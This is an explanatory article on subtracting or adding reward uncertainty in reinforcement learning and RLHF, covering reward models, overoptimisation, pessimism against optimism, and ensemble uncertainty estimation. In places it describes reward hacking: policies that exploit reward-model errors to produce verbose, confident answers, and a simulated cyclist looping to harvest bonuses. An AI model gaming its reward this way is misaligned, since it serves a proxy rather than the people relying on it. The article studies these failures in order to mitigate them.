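# Penalising rewards by model uncertainty in reinforcement learning

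## Why subtract uncertainty from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For many tasks, engineers cannot write the reward as a formula or let the agent practise in the real environment, so they train a neural network to estimate the reward or simulate the environment. Because the training data is limited, some of the network's estimates are wrong, and an agent that maximises estimated reward tends to favour outcomes whose reward is overestimated. One remedy is to subtract from each estimated reward an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. The agent then prefers an outcome with little data over a well-understood one only if its estimated reward is high enough to offset the larger penalty.

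### States, rewards and learned models

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe it roughly as follows. At each step the agent finds itself in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends on $s$ and $a$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards, with later ones counting for less:

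$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. For a walking robot, the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action might be a set of motor commands. For a language model, many researchers treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, so the return is the reward for that one response.

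There is no formula for how good a response is, which is why developers of language models use a reward model, a network trained to score responses from human judgements. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements: to the question of who the South African president is, one language model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. To turn choices like this into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

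$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3 means little unless one knows the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

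A dynamics model estimates the transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each possible next state from a given state and action. It often predicts the reward too. The agent can then practise inside the model, which helps when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. Language models don't need a dynamics model because the next state is the text so far plus whatever the language model has just written.

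*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) defines two common ways of optimising a language model against a reward model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the reward through many small updates to the policy, with a limit on how much each update can change it.

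### How optimisation selects errors

If ten options all have a true value of 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each score is right on average. But if we pick the option with the highest score, that score will average about 1.54, all of which is error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces its figures. The top score averages 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five, so the bias grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. The options need not be equal for this bias to arise. The top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option, and the option picked is worth no more than the truly best one. The overestimate on the pick is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly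 best option, which averages zero, so the average overestimate cannot be negative.

The bias is smaller when the options truly differ in value. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options with evenly spaced true values, again with errors of standard deviation 1. With a gap of 1 between neighbours, the option with the highest score is the best one 73% of the time, and its score overstates its true value by 0.54 on average. With a gap of 3, those figures are 98% and 0.07. This suggests that the bias should get worse late in training, when the agent has discarded the plainly bad options and is choosing among options of nearly equal value.

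Best-of-10 sampling over ten equally good responses is the same experiment, provided the reward model's errors are independent. The resemblance seems to go further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on the labels, and measured how much true reward a policy could gain by optimising against the small ones. A model of choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons predicted the gains very well. In their formula, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Taken at face value and ignoring constants, this means that going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter, so collecting more data helps slowly.

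So far selection has done no harm beyond disappointment. The ten options were all worth the same, and choosing badly among them cost nothing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when true values differ as well. If the score is the true value plus independent normal noise, then each extra point of score brings, on average, an extra

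$$\frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

points of true value. With equal variances, half of every gain in score is real. The real half never turns negative, so under these assumptions more optimisation always helps a little.

Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, with both best-of-n and PPO. This is called overoptimisation, which means training past the point where a higher estimated reward still means a higher true reward. It is also called reward hacking when the policy exploits the reward model's errors. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, training reward keeps climbing in such a run while outside evaluations peak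 and decline, and the typical result is a verbose, confident-sounding answer that is no more helpful than a plainer one.

Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks the assumptions of the formula or something besides noise is at work. Errors of unequal size would be enough to explain what they found. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, study a choice among closed boxes, each with a hidden reward inside and a noisy estimate of it on the outside. In one of their constructions, nearly all the estimates are exact and a few are very noisy. The box with the highest estimate is almost always one of the noisy ones, whose rewards are no better than average, although the best box with an exact estimate has a reward close to the highest of all. If a search begins among well-estimated options and widens until it reaches the noisy ones,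 the true reward of its choice will rise and then fall. Reward models and dynamics models plausibly have such uneven errors, since they tend to be more accurate near their training data than far from it.

### The basic penalty

Subtracting uncertainty can change the ranking only when some scores are more uncertain than others. If every score in the ten-option example has the same uncertainty, all ten fall by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Suppose instead that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, option A has a score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and option B has a score of 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. By the fraction above, A's true value is 1.6 on average and B's is only 0.6, even though B has the higher score. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score leaves A at 1.5 and B at 1, which puts them in the right order.

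The basic uncertainty penalty applies this to every reward that the agent receives:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the estimated reward, $u$ the estimate of its uncertainty and $\lambda$ the penalty strength. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when the noise levels of the boxes differ, some positive multiple of the noise is worth subtracting. Their own result is less encouraging. For some sets of boxes every choice of $\lambda$ does far worse than the best possible rule, because a small $\lambda$ lets the noisiest boxes win and a large one throws out good boxes with moderate noise. And in their setting the noise levels are known exactly, which they never are for a neural network. The linear penalty is best understood as a serviceable heuristic.

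The uncertainty $u$ could be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. A reward model trained only on comparisons between English answers will have high epistemic uncertainty when it scores an answer in Welsh. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data would not remove. Coste and colleagues report that human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. More labels would show more precisely how often people prefer each answer in a pair, but would not make the next annotator's choice predictable.

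Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, argue that a penalty is useful only if $u$ tracks epistemic uncertainty. They also point out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model supplies no measure of uncertainty. Its preference probability can't serve as one, because the model may predict 50% either when ample data show that two answers are equally good or when it has no relevant data about either. So $u$ has to come from somewhere else, most often from the disagreement within an ensemble of models trained for the same task with different seeds or data.

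### How it differs from a KL penalty

Developers of language models already had a standard defence against overoptimisation before anyone tried uncertainty penalties on reward models. It is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. When a policy $\pi$ gives response $a$ to prompt $s$, the penalised reward is

$$r(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

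where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become twenty times likelier than it was under the reference policy costs the agent about 0.3.

That formula does not account for how reliable $r$ is. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with the same score get the same multiplier, even if the reward model's training data held thousands of answers like one of them and none like the other. A response that the reference policy would almost never give stays rare unless its score is very high, however well the data support that score. Replacing $r$ by $r - \lambda u$ in the multiplier gives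 the well-supported response a larger value than the unsupported one, and a developer can use both penalties together. Hahami and colleagues note that the coefficients on distance and reward uncertainty serve different purposes and need not be equal.

The KL penalty takes some account of uncertainty. In the usual recipe, which *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows, annotators compare responses from the reference policy, so staying close to that policy also means staying close to the reward model's training data. Distance from the reference policy is therefore a rough proxy for the reward model's uncertainty. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy stayed the same, and the penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance.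 Stopping early would have had the same effect, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### Shaping, and why the penalty changes the best policy

Adding something to a reward during training is called reward shaping. Its original purpose was to speed up learning with extra hints, but hints can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on every lap.

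Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which hints are safe. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, a potential, to each state, and on every move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The best policy is then exactly what it was before. The reason is a cancellation. The first move adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ to the return, and the second, after discounting, adds $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ terms drop out. The same happens at every later step until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That amount depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards, so it shifts the return of every policy equally. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive constant, any other change to the reward can alter the best policy in some environment.

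An uncertainty penalty is shaping in the loose sense, but it generally lacks the safe form. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a quick test for the case without discounting: the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop that returns to its starting state. The cyclist's bonuses fail because they sum to more than zero. The penalties $-\lambda u$ are never positive, so they fail because they sum to less than zero around any loop through uncertain states. The exception, as with the ten equal options, is when $u$ is the same everywhere, in a task that never ends and has $\gamma$ below 1. The penalty then equals the shaping term for a constant potential of $\lambda u/(1-\gamma)$, and the best policy does not change.

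An uncertainty penalty is meant to change which policy is best, because the policy that scores highest under the estimated reward may do so because of errors in the estimate. The penalty therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which gives the agent hints without changing the best policy. If $u$ is large around the truly best behaviour, the penalty will steer the agent away from it.

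## Deciding whether to subtract uncertainty or add it: the effect on exploration

A penalty on uncertainty steers an agent away from behaviour it has little data about. Whether this is wise depends on whether trying the behaviour would produce more data. If the dataset is fixed, the agent cannot correct a wrong estimate, so avoiding uncertain options is prudent. If the agent can act and observe the result, it can correct the estimate, and the usual advice is to reverse the sign and use $r + \lambda u$, where $\lambda u$ is an exploration bonus. Researchers call acting on the lowered estimate pessimism and acting on the raised one optimism.

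When deciding whether to subtract or add uncertainty, data should be treated as fixed if training collects no new feedback that would correct the estimate. For example, a language model trained with PPO against a frozen reward model constantly produces new responses, but nobody labels them, so the reward model's errors remain.

### With fixed data, subtract

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states. The agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two arms whose true mean rewards are 1 and 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset holds many rewards from the first arm and only one from the second. An agent that picks the arm with the highest average will choose the bad arm whenever that single reward is above roughly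 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Collecting more data on the good arm doesn't help, because the error is in the estimate for the bad arm.

Their remedy is to subtract from each average a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rewards averaged. With 999 rewards from the good arm and one from the bad, their formula at 90% confidence gives penalties of about 0.09 and 3.0. The single reward would have to exceed about 3.9 for the bad arm to score higher, which happens in fewer than one in 10,000 datasets.

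The general argument takes one line. Write $r(a)$ for the true reward of action $a$ and $\hat r(a)$ for its estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within $u(a)$ of the truth. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the action that maximises $\hat r(a) - u(a)$. Then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - u(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a^*) - u(a^*) \;\ge\; r(a^*) - 2u(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the estimate for $\hat a$ is too high by at most $u(\hat a)$. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest penalised score, and the third because the estimate for $a^*$ is too low by at most $u(a^*)$. So the agent loses at most $2u(a^*)$, however bad the estimates for the other actions are.

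The other two rules lack this protection. By similar steps, an agent that maximises $\hat r$ alone can lose up to $u(a^*) + u(\hat a)$, and one that maximises $\hat r + u$ can lose up to $2u(\hat a)$. Both bounds include the uncertainty of the action the agent chooses, and the bonus favours actions with high uncertainty.

The argument also works with any other action in place of $a^*$. So even if the dataset contains nothing about the best action, the agent still does nearly as well as the best action that the data covers well.

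### What the data has to cover

Because only $u(a^*)$ appears in the bound, the dataset needs to be informative about one good action and can be silent about the rest. Chen and colleagues express this through a coefficient $C^*$, which in a bandit is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. With $N$ rewards in total and $A$ arms, the loss is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

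with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $N$ is large enough for the best arm to have a reasonable number of samples. If the best arm supplies a tenth of the data, then going from 10 arms to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 30% (at $\delta = 0.05$), even though most of the new arms may have hardly any data. The agent doesn't need to know $C^*$.

In a task with many steps, $C^*$ is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. If $C^*$ is finite, the data has single-policy coverage. Earlier theory required all-policy coverage, in which the ratio stays bounded for every policy the agent might consider. Few real datasets come close to that. Hospital records, for instance, contain almost only treatments that doctors thought sensible.

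Coverage of states and actions is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole sequences. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate this with a task that has one state and two actions, and data from a policy that chooses at random. A given sequence of 20 actions would appear about once in a million attempts, but a moderately sized dataset contains enough examples of both actions to evaluate any policy.

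Chen and colleagues extend the penalty to such tasks by subtracting it at every step of the calculation that works backwards from later rewards to earlier ones. The number of samples needed to find a good policy grows with the number of states and with $C^*$, but hardly at all with the number of actions. This can be far too few samples to estimate most of the environment's transition probabilities accurately, since there are ten million of them with 1,000 states and 10 actions.

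This argument has limits. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when $C^*$ is infinite, because the best policy visits something the data never contains, no method can reliably find that policy without further assumptions. The argument also assumes that $u$ bounds the error, which is fair for averages of independent rewards but much more doubtful for neural networks.

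An experiment in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) isolates the effect of the penalty on fixed data by comparing two policies derived from the same fitted model. One chose actions by their mean estimated value, and the other by the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. The penalised policy did better at all five sample sizes, but its advantage fell from 0.053 to 0.004 as the data grew. It also chose less often the one action that the dataset covered poorly. With the least data, it chose that action in 23% of test states, compared with 49% for the unpenalised policy. With the most data, the figures were 0.1% and 2%. So the penalty seems to work as the theory predicts, and it matters mostly when data is scarce.

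### With new data, subtracting can lock the agent in

Suppose now that the agent keeps acting and learning. Arm A has averaged 0.5 over 100 trials and arm B has averaged 0.6 over 4. Take $u = 1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of trials, and $\lambda = 1$.

| | Average | Trials | $u$ | Average − $u$ | Average + $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Arm B | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

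If the agent subtracts uncertainty, it picks A. Each new trial of A slightly reduces A's uncertainty, so A's score rises towards 0.5. B's score stays at 0.1 because B gets no new trials. Unless A's average falls sharply, the agent will never try B again. The guarantee from fixed data still holds, since it allows a loss of up to $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ here, but the agent's own choices prevent that bound from improving.

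An agent that adds uncertainty picks B. If B's true mean is 0.6, B's score falls towards 0.6 but stays above A's, and the agent has found the better arm. If B's true mean is 0.3, B's average and bonus both shrink, and after about 15 more trials its score drops below A's 0.6. By then the agent has lost about 3 points of reward in total. An agent that ignores B when B's true mean is 0.6 loses 0.1 on every trial for as long as it runs, or 100 points over a thousand trials.

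The optimistic rule's bound of $2u(\hat a)$ is unattractive for fixed data but useful online, because choosing $\hat a$ produces data about $\hat a$. The agent can therefore lose a lot only on an action that it is about to learn a lot about. In Steier's terms, exploring lets an agent build its own coverage instead of inheriting it from fixed data. Chen and colleagues prove that with a slightly larger bonus, proportional to $\sqrt{\log T / n}$ over $T$ trials, an arm that is worse than the best by a gap $\Delta$ gets a number of trials proportional to $\log T / \Delta^2$. The average loss per trial then goes to zero as $T$ grows.

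The bonus is harder to get right with neural networks. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) point out that an optimistic agent must overestimate the true value, but not so much that the estimate becomes useless. They found the resulting estimation error significantly more troublesome in deep reinforcement learning than in small tasks where a table can hold every value. When they reduced that error, optimistic agents could match the best methods of the time on continuous control.

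A bonus on rewards also gives the agent no reason to visit an uncertain place for the first time. The agent receives it only after arriving, so the bonus encourages only return visits. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes adding the bonus directly to the estimated value of each action instead. The bonus uses the largest error in an ensemble, which is high for actions the agent has never tried.

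### Exploring with one sign and deploying with the other

An agent that is still learning uses its estimates to decide what to try next and which policy to keep. It can add uncertainty to the estimates for one decision and subtract it for the other.

The best-known example comes from actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates the return that follows an action. The critic's errors lead to the selection problem described earlier, because the actor learns to favour actions whose returns the critic overestimates. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates. The lower estimate equals the mean of the two minus half the gap between them, so this is an uncertainty penalty with $\lambda = 1$, applied to returns instead of single rewards.

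In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) argue that this penalty harms exploration, an effect they call pessimistic underexploration. If the lower estimate has a false peak at some action, the actor moves towards it and concentrates its choices there. It then rarely samples the distant actions whose results would show that the peak is false. A false peak in an upper estimate does less damage because the agent tries that action, gets a lower return than estimated and corrects the critic.

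Optimistic Actor-Critic still uses the lower estimate for training both networks and for the policy it finally deploys. To collect data, it shifts each action in the direction that raises an upper estimate, which is the mean of the two estimates plus a multiple of half the gap between them. A limit on the KL divergence between the exploring policy and the trained one keeps the shift small. Because training uses the lower estimate, the optimism can affect the critic only through the data the agent gathers.

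They tested it on five simulated robots. On Humanoid, the hardest, it reached a return of 5,033 ± 147 against 4,586 ± 117 for SAC (90% confidence intervals), an improvement of about 10%. The gain on Ant was small, there was none on Walker, and the results on HalfCheetah varied too much to judge. A more informative experiment directly tested whether to add or subtract uncertainty, by replacing the upper estimate with the lower one during exploration and keeping the rest of the algorithm, including the shift. Performance fell on Humanoid and changed little or not at all on the other robots. So adding uncertainty rather than subtracting it mattered in the most complex task, and in the easier ones the ordinary randomness of the policy was apparently enough exploration.

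If the benefit depends on the task, the agent might learn the right amount of optimism for itself. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (Moskovitz et al., 2021) treats degrees of optimism as the arms of a bandit and picks one for each episode based on the returns that followed earlier picks. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead proposes starting the actor with an optimistic shift that favours actions with high epistemic uncertainty, then decaying the shift during training so that it doesn't bias the final policy.

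*Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) gives the actor and critic separate settings, each of which can range from pessimistic to optimistic. The paper's reasons are that too much pessimism makes the agent explore too little and too much optimism leads to excessive risks and poor convergence.

An algorithm can also add uncertainty for one player and subtract it for another. In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent trains against an adversary that disturbs it. Among the dynamics that fit the data, the algorithm uses those most favourable to the agent to choose the agent's policy and those least favourable to choose the adversary's. The agent therefore explores promising behaviour while preparing for the worst disturbance.

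### Bonuses on learned rewards

So far we have assumed that the environment supplies the true reward after each action. When the reward comes from a reward model instead, trying an uncertain behaviour doesn't correct the model unless somebody then labels that behaviour. An uncertainty bonus therefore makes sense only if labelling continues during training.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a case with simulated robot arms. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on a teacher's comparisons between short clips of the robot's behaviour. The agent's reward is the mean of the three predictions plus a bonus, which is a multiple of their standard deviation. The multiple starts at 0.05, for rewards between −1 and 1, and decays during training. The teacher periodically compares new clips, and RUNE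 trains the reward models again. The bonus steers the robot towards behaviour for which the models' predictions differ, so the clips the teacher sees are more likely to be informative.

The table gives success rates at the end of training, using the smaller of two labelling budgets for each task. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Without bonus | With bonus |
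|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94 ± 8% | 99 ± 2% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80 ± 8% | 90 ± 14% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64 ± 45% | 80 ± 40% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86 ± 28% | 99 ± 2% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35 ± 31% | 51 ± 27% |

The button task used a PPO-based learner, and the other tasks used an off-policy one. The direction of the effect is consistent, but with five runs and spreads this wide, no single row is strong evidence. Liang and colleagues also measured the learned reward directly in the door-opening task and found that it was closer to the true reward with the bonus. Agents learned faster with RUNE than with bonuses based on the novelty of states or on errors in predicting the next state. But the design favours RUNE in two ways. The teacher was a script that compared clips by their true reward and never made a mistake, so disagreement between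 the models could not come from noisy labels. RUNE was also compared only with no bonus or with other bonuses, not with a penalty.

Optimistic preference learning for language models follows a similar loop. In the version analysed in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy in each round, obtains a preference between them, and refits the reward model to all comparisons so far. It then adds an uncertainty bonus to the reward and computes the best policy for the total.

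The mathematics of reward uncertainty does not itself settle the sign. Hahami and colleagues derive an adjusted reward of

$$\pm\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\pm r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the plausible values of the reward and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose a response is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The plus signs give 0.72 and the minus signs give 0.28, on either side of the plain average of 0.5.

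Some attempts at optimism for language models have no effect. One approach trains the reward model, without estimating uncertainty, to fit the comparisons while also preferring reward functions under which the best achievable score is high. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that, with the usual KL penalty, this preference does not change the set of resulting policies. This is because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so training can raise the best achievable score by adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, which changes no comparison and no policy.

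Chen and colleagues describe a repair called value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO). It measures the best achievable score relative to the average score of a fixed calibration policy, so that adding a constant gains nothing. The method trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by minimising

$$\text{preference loss} + k\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

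where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment and the responses $a$ in the average come from the calibration policy. The preference loss measures how badly the policy fits the comparisons. With new comparisons arriving, $k$ is $+1$, and minimising the second term makes the calibration policy's responses less likely, which pushes the policy towards something different. With a fixed set of comparisons, $k$ is $-1$, and the same term pulls the policy back towards those responses.

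VPO's average loss per round is guaranteed to shrink as rounds accumulate, but the bound contains the factor $e^{2R + R/\beta}$, where $R$ limits the size of the rewards. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 160,000. The theorem therefore supports the choice of sign in principle, but gives little indication of how many comparisons a real language model would need.

### Optimism about rewards, pessimism about safety

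An optimistic agent learns from its mistakes, but it can't do so if the first one destroys it. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider a Mars rover that knows neither the scientific value of each location nor how safe the ground is. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, adds uncertainty to the estimate of scientific value and subtracts it from the estimate of safety.

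The rover starts in a few locations known to be safe. From noisy measurements, it computes a lower and an upper bound on the safety of each location. It adds a new location to its safe set only if the lower bound for a nearby location, minus the most that safety could change over the distance between them, still meets the threshold. It must also be able to reach the location and return. In the first phase, the rover enlarges the safe set by visiting the locations at its edge where safety is most uncertain. In the second phase, it plans with the upper bound on the reward but never leaves the safe set. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe location and ends up with a policy close to the best one available within the safe set. The proof requires a known limit on how sharply safety and reward can change from place to place.

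In a simulation on real Martian terrain, with slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, the rover had no safety violations with the paper's algorithm and one with an earlier algorithm. The paper also reports that its algorithm certified 1,979 locations as safe, against 674 for the earlier one. The figure of 1,979 is hard to interpret because the terrain is a 40 by 40 grid, which has only 1,600 locations.

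### Using uncertainty to choose what to label

Uncertainty can also guide data collection without being added to the agent's reward as a bonus. In *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) start with a fixed dataset of states and actions without rewards, and a budget for labelling a small part of it. Their method, SURE, chooses one label at a time. After each label, it refits the reward model, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from every predicted reward and trains a policy on the result. High uncertainty therefore makes a state a better candidate for labelling, but it also lowers the reward used for that state in training the policy until someone labels it.

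Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what to label. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy's loss has one part that depends on the fixed recorded data and another that depends on the uncertainty of the rewards that the best policy would collect. This is the many-step version of the bound of $2u(a^*)$. Labelling a state that no good policy visits therefore reduces uncertainty without improving the policy. Since the best policy is unknown, SURE multiplies each candidate's uncertainty by a measure of how readily it leads to states that currently look valuable. It also mixes in the distribution of the recorded data, in case those value estimates are wrong.

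Across four simulated navigation and locomotion tasks, with 50 trials for each method, SURE reached 95% of the return available with full labelling after labelling between 0.15% and 3.17% of the states. In the largest maze it needed 0.15%, while choosing states to label by uncertainty alone needed 2.79%, barely less than the 2.88% for choosing at random. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, uncertainty alone needed 2.49%, much less than the 7.06% for random choice, but SURE needed only 0.71%.

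## Estimating the uncertainty and checking the estimate

Both the penalty and the exploration bonus need an uncertainty estimate $u$ for every reward, but an ordinary reward model outputs only the reward. Most methods for estimating $u$ compare the outputs of several models. Others use a single model's internal features, or train the model to predict a spread as well as a reward. The methods differ widely in how much computation they need, and some measure noise in the labels rather than a lack of data.

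### Separating lack of data from noise

Suppose that an ensemble of reward models predicts how annotators will judge two pairs of responses. For the first pair, every model gives response A a 50% chance of winning. For the second, half of the models give response A a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, but only the second pair divides the models. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimators for reward models, uses a standard identity to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If $p$ is one model's predicted probability and $\bar p$ the average over models, then

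$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p \text{ across models}}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p(1-p)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The total uncertainty is 0.25 for both pairs. For the first pair, all of it is aleatoric, while for the second, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric. A penalty should include only the epistemic part.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness is in the annotator's choice. Under these assumptions, any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

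### Ensembles

The commonest method is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, made copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned every copy on human comparisons. Each copy also had its own bootstrap sample of the data. Every comparison counted double or not at all, with equal probability, so each copy learned from about half of them. If $K$ models give a response the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the estimated reward is their mean $\bar r$, and the usual uncertainty estimate is their standard deviation:

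$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

When data is limited, many settings of a network's weights fit it almost equally well. Models trained with different random seeds and data samples reach different settings, and they tend to agree where the data determines the answer and disagree elsewhere. The disagreement within an ensemble of such models therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, but it can't reveal an error that all the members share. Shared errors are more likely when every member starts from the same pretrained model.

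An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much compute to train and run as a single model, and about five times as much storage. Sharing most of the network among the members reduces both. *RewardUQ* tested one such version, in which a single frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and 20 small networks each compute a reward from them. An extra term in the training loss keeps each small network close to its own random starting weights, so the networks continue to differ where the data doesn't force them to agree. But if the shared features leave out a difference between two responses, none of the small networks can detect it.

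Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. It scores the same response many times, each time setting a random selection of features to zero, and uses the standard deviation of the scores as $u$. This spread is also meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. The extra passes take little compute if only the last layer has to run again. The size of $u$ depends partly on the share of features the developer chooses to set to zero.

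### Noise in a small ensemble

With few members, the estimated variance is itself very uncertain. If the members' rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, the sample variance behaves like the average of $K-1$ independent squared errors. Each squared error has a relative error of $\sqrt 2$, and averaging divides that by $\sqrt{K-1}$. The relative error of the variance is therefore

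$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for an ensemble of five. The table extends the calculation to other sizes and to the standard deviation, whose error is roughly half as large.

| Members | Relative error of variance | Relative error of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 46% |
| 5 | 71% | 34% |
| 10 | 47% | 23% |
| 20 | 32% | 16% |
| 42 | 22% | 11% |

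An error of 71% means that when two responses have the same true uncertainty and independent errors, an ensemble of five will give one more than twice the variance of the other about half the time. Reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members.

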